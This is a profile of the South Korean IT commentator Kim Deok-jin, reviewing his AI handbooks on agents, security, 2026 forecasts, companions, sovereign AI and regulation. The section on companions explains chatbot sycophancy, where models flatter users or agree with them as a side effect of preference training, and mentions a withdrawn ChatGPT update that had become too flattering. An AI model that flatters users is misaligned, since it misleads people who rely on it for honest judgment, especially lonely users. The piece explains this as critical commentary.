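# Kim Deok-jin: the career of a South Korean IT critic and AI commentator

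## Education, posts and broadcasting work

Kim Deok-jin (김덕진) is a South Korean IT critic who directs the IT Communication Research Institute (IT커뮤니케이션연구소) and explains artificial intelligence to the general public, mostly through lectures and a series of handbooks on AI tools. An IT critic, or IT 평론가, explains technology to people outside the industry and judges it for them. Koreans also use the word 평론가 for film and literary critics. His publisher prefers "IT communicator", a term that covers explaining but not judging. It probably describes his daily work better, since he shows office workers, students and public bodies what new AI products do and how to use them.

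He seems to have started this work by the beginning of 2014. In January 2024, the blogger TRC 트랜코 (2024) credited him with more than ten years in IT communication in *내 손안의 AI 비서* ("The AI assistant in my hand"). His publisher still wrote "over a decade" in October 2025, so the phrase is only a rough guide to when he started. The publisher's accounts of him begin with this work and leave out his degrees and any earlier employer.

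Kim had the title of director by June 2024, when the publisher used it to promote Kim and Seo (2024), *Chatbot 2025 Trends & Utilization Encyclopedia*. He wrote that book with Seo Seung-wan, a prompt engineer (a specialist in wording instructions to chatbots). He had the same title when two more books came out in 2025. Kim and Kim (2025), *AI Agent Trends & Utilization Encyclopedia*, written with the strategic planning consultant Kim A-ram, appeared in July, and Kim (2025), *AI 2026 Trends & Application Encyclopedia*, which he wrote alone, appeared in October.

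It is less clear what kind of organization Kim directs. The Korean word for a research institute, 연구소, can refer to a state laboratory or to one consultant's office, and the publisher gives no founder, founding year or legal form. It credits the lectures, consulting and books to Kim and his co-authors by name, never to the institute, and mentions no post there for either co-author. The institute may be a name for Kim's own practice, or it may have staff whom the publisher had no reason to mention in a book advertisement.

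Kim may also have taught at a university. According to the blog TRC 트랜코, he was a professor in the Department of Computer and AI Engineering at Sejong Cyber University, an online university in Seoul, in January 2024. The blogger calls him 교수님, which Koreans use to address both full-time and adjunct teachers, so his rank is unclear. The blog post also contains errors. Its list of further reading credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with a book he did not write, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, and the fifth author listed is Geoff Colvin in the Korean version but Jerry Kaplan in the English one. The blogger probably copied the university and department from an author profile, since they are so specific, but the publisher does not mention the professorship in promoting any of the three later handbooks.

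The only information on his screen work is view counts from his publisher. It called him a "10 million view IT communicator" when promoting Kim and Seo, and had raised the number to 14 million by July 2025. In the English translation of the July promotion, the 14 million views are for a single video. A total across many appearances seems more likely, since the publisher had attached the earlier number to Kim himself. The publisher names no channel, station or programme, so it is unclear whether he had a regular slot or made a series of guest appearances.

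In promoting Kim and Kim, the publisher claims that Kim Deok-jin and Kim A-ram lecture to and advise hundreds of companies and local governments a year. Elsewhere it also lists schools as clients. For the handbooks, Kim and Seo picked their 60 chatbots, and Kim later picked 30 AI tools, to suit the needs of people he had met at lectures. One case study in his book with Kim A-ram covers how the fire service headquarters of Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, introduced AI, though the publisher does not identify the headquarters as a client.

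The audience figures come from the same advertising. In June 2024 the publisher said Kim had met 10,000 people at lectures. In October 2025, promoting Kim's newest handbook, it put the number at more than 50,000 over three years. If both figures measure the same thing and the three years began in October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Kim met 10,000 people in the first twenty months and another 40,000 in the next sixteen, about five times as many a month. Demand for AI training may have risen that steeply, but some of the increase may be due to a change in what was counted. The later figure includes consulting sessions, while the earlier one covers only lectures, over a period the publisher does not give.

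The publisher's claim of "thousands of lectures" in those three years is harder to accept. Even 2,000 lectures would mean about thirteen a week, every week of the year, to an average audience of 25. Kim also wrote or co-wrote three handbooks of more than 400 pages each in the same period. Perhaps the count includes sessions that colleagues gave, or perhaps the original Korean phrase was vaguer than the translation. Another passage of the same promotion uses "thousands" for the businesses, government offices and schools where the sessions took place. That is also hard to accept, because even with "hundreds" of clients a year, he and Kim A-ram would have needed nearly 700 different ones every year to reach 2,000. The figure of 50,000 people is easier to believe, since a hundred lectures a year to about 170 people each would be enough to reach it.

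## Books and public statements on AI

Kim has written or co-written at least four AI handbooks, all subtitled *Trend and Utilization Encyclopedia*. The earliest known one, *AI 2024*, was out by 29 January 2024, when the blogger TRC 트랜코 introduced it as Kim's latest book and named no co-author. The blogger describes it as a guide to using AI in daily life and at work, and mentions ChatGPT and SK Telecom's assistant, A. (에이닷), in the headline. The blogger also asks readers to picture AI agents helping people in public places, a forecast that may be Kim's or the blogger's own. The library of 한국생명공학연구원, a government-funded bioscience institute, lists the book in its catalogue.

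The chatbot handbook with Seo Seung-wan followed in June 2024, and Kim and Kim's *AI Agent* came out in July 2025. By then, the publisher was describing the recent history of AI as a change in what users wanted. In this account, users marvelled in 2022 that a machine could answer questions, learned in 2024 to get good answers from it, and expected it in 2025 to do the work. Kim's choice of co-authors fits this account, since he wrote about chatbots with a prompt engineer and about agents with a planning consultant.

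The two handbooks of 2025 are also the main evidence, though limited, of what Kim thinks about AI. His publisher quotes nothing he has said on air or in the press about AI safety or regulation, and mentions no critic of his forecasts. The publisher's long contents lists for the books show which subjects he chose and sometimes which way he leans, but not his reasons.

### Handing work to agents

An AI agent carries out a multi-step task for a user, whereas an ordinary chatbot only gives answers. Kim and Kim describe three core characteristics of agents: they pursue a goal, act with some autonomy and adapt. The publisher's clearest example is Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser for the user. It opens the Korean travel site Yanolja, searches for a hotel that fits the request, books a room and pays.

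The publisher overstates this by advertising it as work "without human intervention". OpenAI built Operator to hand the browser back to the user for logins and payment details. The precaution makes sense, because a wrong booking costs money and a web page can contain text written to mislead the agent. Kim and Kim may explain this in their passage on Operator's limitations.

Operator also shows how quickly a book like *AI Agent* goes out of date. OpenAI launched Operator's successor, ChatGPT's agent mode, on 17 July 2025, one day before the date on the bookseller's note about the book. It shut Operator down soon afterwards, and Kim teaches agent mode instead in his October handbook.

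*AI Agent* is mostly instructional, but Kim and Kim include some criticism. They ask whether Manus, an agent that can build a website from a short request, is a real innovation or a repackaging of existing technology. They also give five reasons companies' AI projects fail.

Most of the security advice is in the last chapter, in a part for start-ups and small firms. Kim and Kim describe three advantages and four limitations of building on open-source language models, propose a hybrid approach, and then discuss the security risks of agents and ways to reduce them. "Hybrid" probably means that a firm keeps its sensitive work on a model it runs itself and sends the rest to a commercial service.

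An open model can help with security because a firm can run it on its own computers and keep its documents there. If staff use the developer's app instead, the documents go to the developer's servers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, shook stock markets in January 2025 with a cheap open model. A firm that distrusts DeepSeek's app can still run DeepSeek's model on its own computers. Kim and Kim discuss the arguments over DeepSeek's openness, security and ethics in a short essay.

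They seem less careful about NotebookLM, Google's program for searching and summarizing a user's own documents. One heading, in translation, calls it an assistant "without security concerns", and the publisher promises that it keeps a company's internal data secure. But NotebookLM runs on Google's servers, so a company that uses it has to trust Google with its files. Many companies would accept that, but they should know this is a security decision.

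### The forecasts for 2026

Kim's latest confirmed handbook, *AI 2026* for short, appeared on 21 October 2025 (472 pages, ISBN 9791193674321). The first chapter names ten trends, and the other seven teach readers to use the products. Kim calls 2026 the start of an "AI Big Bang" and the second act of an AI war. His trends, in order, are:

1. the end of ChatGPT's dominance
2. physical AI, meaning robots and other machines that AI controls
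3. small models
4. assistants that remember users and speak first
5. AI systems that search and choose on people's behalf
6. AI companions
7. one-person businesses
8. companies organized around AI
9. sovereign AI
10. AI governance

Of Kim's claims, the one about ChatGPT comes closest to a firm forecast. Kim looks for lessons in Netscape, whose browser led the market in the mid-1990s until Microsoft bundled a free rival with Windows. If OpenAI is in Netscape's position, Google is most obviously in Microsoft's, since it can put its Gemini models into Android phones, the Chrome browser and its search engine. Kim also sees a new direction for OpenAI as a platform company.

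Kim's forecast is hard to test because dominance can mean having the most users, the most revenue or the best model, and OpenAI could lose one of those leads and keep the others. Still, his practical advice fits the forecast. His chapter on general-purpose chatbots has thirteen entries for Gemini, ten for ChatGPT and seven for Anthropic's Claude.

Kim and Kim described five stages of AI development in July, but in October, in the section on physical AI, Kim was "revisiting" four. He probably switched between two industry schemes. OpenAI's has five levels, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organization, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, uses four that end with physical AI. Kim also writes in both books that AI is evolving "in parallel". If he means that the stages overlap, the choice of scheme matters less.

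The fourth trend has more to do with risk. Kim says AI companies want their products to remember users because it locks them in. Once a chatbot has stored a user's job, habits and writing style, a rival product has to start from nothing, so the user is less likely to leave. In the next chapter, he nevertheless shows readers how to tell a chatbot about themselves and how to choose secure data settings. Perhaps he thinks the convenience is worth the risk for someone who understands it.

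### Companions and flattery

Kim dates the era of AI companions, chatbots that people use for company or emotional support, from what he calls the Ghibli effect. In the spring of 2025, people around the world used ChatGPT's new image generator to turn their photographs into pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. This is an odd starting point, since an image generator doesn't offer companionship. He may mean that many people who came to ChatGPT for the pictures then stayed to talk to it.

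He then explains the appeal of companions, describes several services and discusses their "shadow", including the flattery that he calls a sweet poison. A chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them is usually called sycophancy. It comes at least partly from training, in which people compare answers and developers adjust the model towards the ones they prefer. People often prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. The effect can be worse with a companion, because a lonely user may have nobody else to disagree with them.

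After describing the problem, Kim covers what AI companies are doing to keep such relationships healthy and gives advice to users. He returns to that advice two chapters later, in a tip with six prompt strategies against flattery. The publisher's promotional material does not list the strategies, but prompts of this kind usually tell the chatbot to argue against the user's view or to list a plan's weaknesses before its strengths. Such prompts would fit the rest of that chapter, where Kim tells readers to demand sources and verification.

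Prompts like these should help an office worker who wants an honest opinion on a report. They will probably do less for the people in Kim's chapter on companions, because someone who opens an app for comfort has little reason to ask it for criticism, and the people most attached to a flattering chatbot are the least likely to notice the flattery. The companies' own measures matter more for these users because they work without any effort from the user.

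### Sovereign AI and the private PC

Sovereign AI is AI built on a country's own models, data and computing, so that the country depends less on foreign companies. Kim calls data the heart of it, then discusses infrastructure and Korean-made chips, and ends with the balance between global partnerships and strategic autonomy. He does not seem to be arguing for complete independence, which would conflict with a handbook that mostly teaches foreign products.

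His account follows government policy closely. *The Lee Jae-myung Administration's Artificial Intelligence Promotion Policy*, from the German political foundation FES, describes President Lee's goal of making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers and his campaign pledge of 100 trillion won (roughly 70 billion dollars). The national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) presented that goal with twelve policy areas on 8 September 2025, according to its action plan for 2026 to 2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). Kim's book came out six weeks later and repeats the government's slogan about a leap into the top three almost word for word, so on this trend he was explaining an existing policy more than predicting one. The February 2026 plan kept the goal, and securing AI models is one of its twelve areas.

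Kim's fourth chapter is practical and covers AI that readers install on their own PCs. It includes models from the Korean developers SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, LG AI Research and the start-up Upstage. Two of these developers have close links to the government. FES reports that Lee chose his science minister from LG's AI institute and a senior secretary from Naver Cloud.

The publisher introduces this chapter by asking whether people can use AI on sensitive business information. Kim's answer is to run a downloaded model without an internet connection. Kim starts with Gemma, from Google, and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which both keep a document as private as a Korean model would when they run offline. Korean models may have other advantages, such as handling the Korean language better, and they give the country some protection if foreign developers stop releasing theirs.

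Hardware is another limit. One of Kim's examples, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, has 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 16 gigabytes, all the memory that many office laptops have. Kim also covers a "Lite" version of SK Telecom's model, which needs much less. Models small enough for a laptop usually give weaker answers than the large commercial ones, so a reader with confidential files has to decide how much quality to give up. Kim has readers compare the answers of several local models, which helps them decide.

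### Regulation

For his last trend, Kim compares the United States, Texas, the European Union, China and South Korea. He says the United States has moved from regulating AI to accelerating innovation, while China promotes multilateral cooperation against an American bloc of allies. 국가인공지능전략위원회 described the two countries' July 2025 plans similarly, summarizing the American plan as a set of measures to strengthen leadership in AI and the Chinese plan as a bid to lead on technical standards and multilateral cooperation.

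Kim singles out the focus on intent in Texas's AI law, TRAIGA, which took effect on 1 January 2026. For example, a company is liable if it builds or uses an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but a discriminatory result alone does not prove that intent. This protects developers from liability for accidents, but it also leaves a gap, because a hiring model can learn a bias from old records without anyone intending it.

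Kim describes the European Union as building trust through strong regulation. He therefore does not seem to see regulation only as an obstacle to innovation, since people may be more willing to use products they trust. He places South Korea on a "human-centered path" that balances promotion and regulation.

That is a fair description of the country's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, three months after the book. The Act commits the state to supporting the AI industry, but also requires companies to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems. These include some systems used in hiring, where Kim forecast in his fifth trend that AI selection would spread. The government's later plan leans towards promotion. 국가인공지능전략위원회 lists "AI regulatory innovation" (AI규제혁신) among the plan's twelve areas, a phrase that usually means loosening rules in Korean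 policy language.

The outline of Kim's chapter does not show what he would give up when the two aims conflict, for example whether he would delay a useful medical system until someone had tested it for bias. That choice is harder than supporting "balance", which is an easy position for a commentator to hold, especially one who trains both companies and public bodies.

### Jobs, deepfakes and control

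On jobs, Kim focuses mostly on what people can gain by using AI. Kim and Kim describe a widening gap in how well people use it and announce an era of the "smart minority". Their example is Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, which reached 140 billion won (about 100 million dollars) in annual recurring revenue within a year. That figure is a projection, usually the latest month's subscription revenue multiplied by twelve, so Cursor had not yet earned that much. In *AI 2026*, Kim extends the idea to one-person businesses and to Korean hopes of a one-person "unicorn", a start-up worth a billion dollars. He also acknowledges "challenges" in a changing labour market and ends the book with an epilogue on resilience.

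This is useful advice for an individual, who may well keep a job or start a business by learning the tools sooner than others. It works less well for everyone, because if five people with AI can do the work of fifty, teaching all fifty to use it does not bring back the other forty-five jobs. New businesses may create enough work to replace those jobs, and Kim's seventh trend seems to rest on that hope.

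Neither of the 2025 handbooks has a heading on deepfakes or on people losing control of AI. The first omission is more surprising, because Kim teaches skills used to make deepfakes, such as producing ID photos, keeping a character's face the same across several images, and making a video from a photograph and a line of text. He may warn against misuse in those lessons. Loss of control is a less natural subject for an instruction book, though Kim and Kim come near it when they rank agents by autonomy and describe a shift from AI that supports decisions to AI that makes them.
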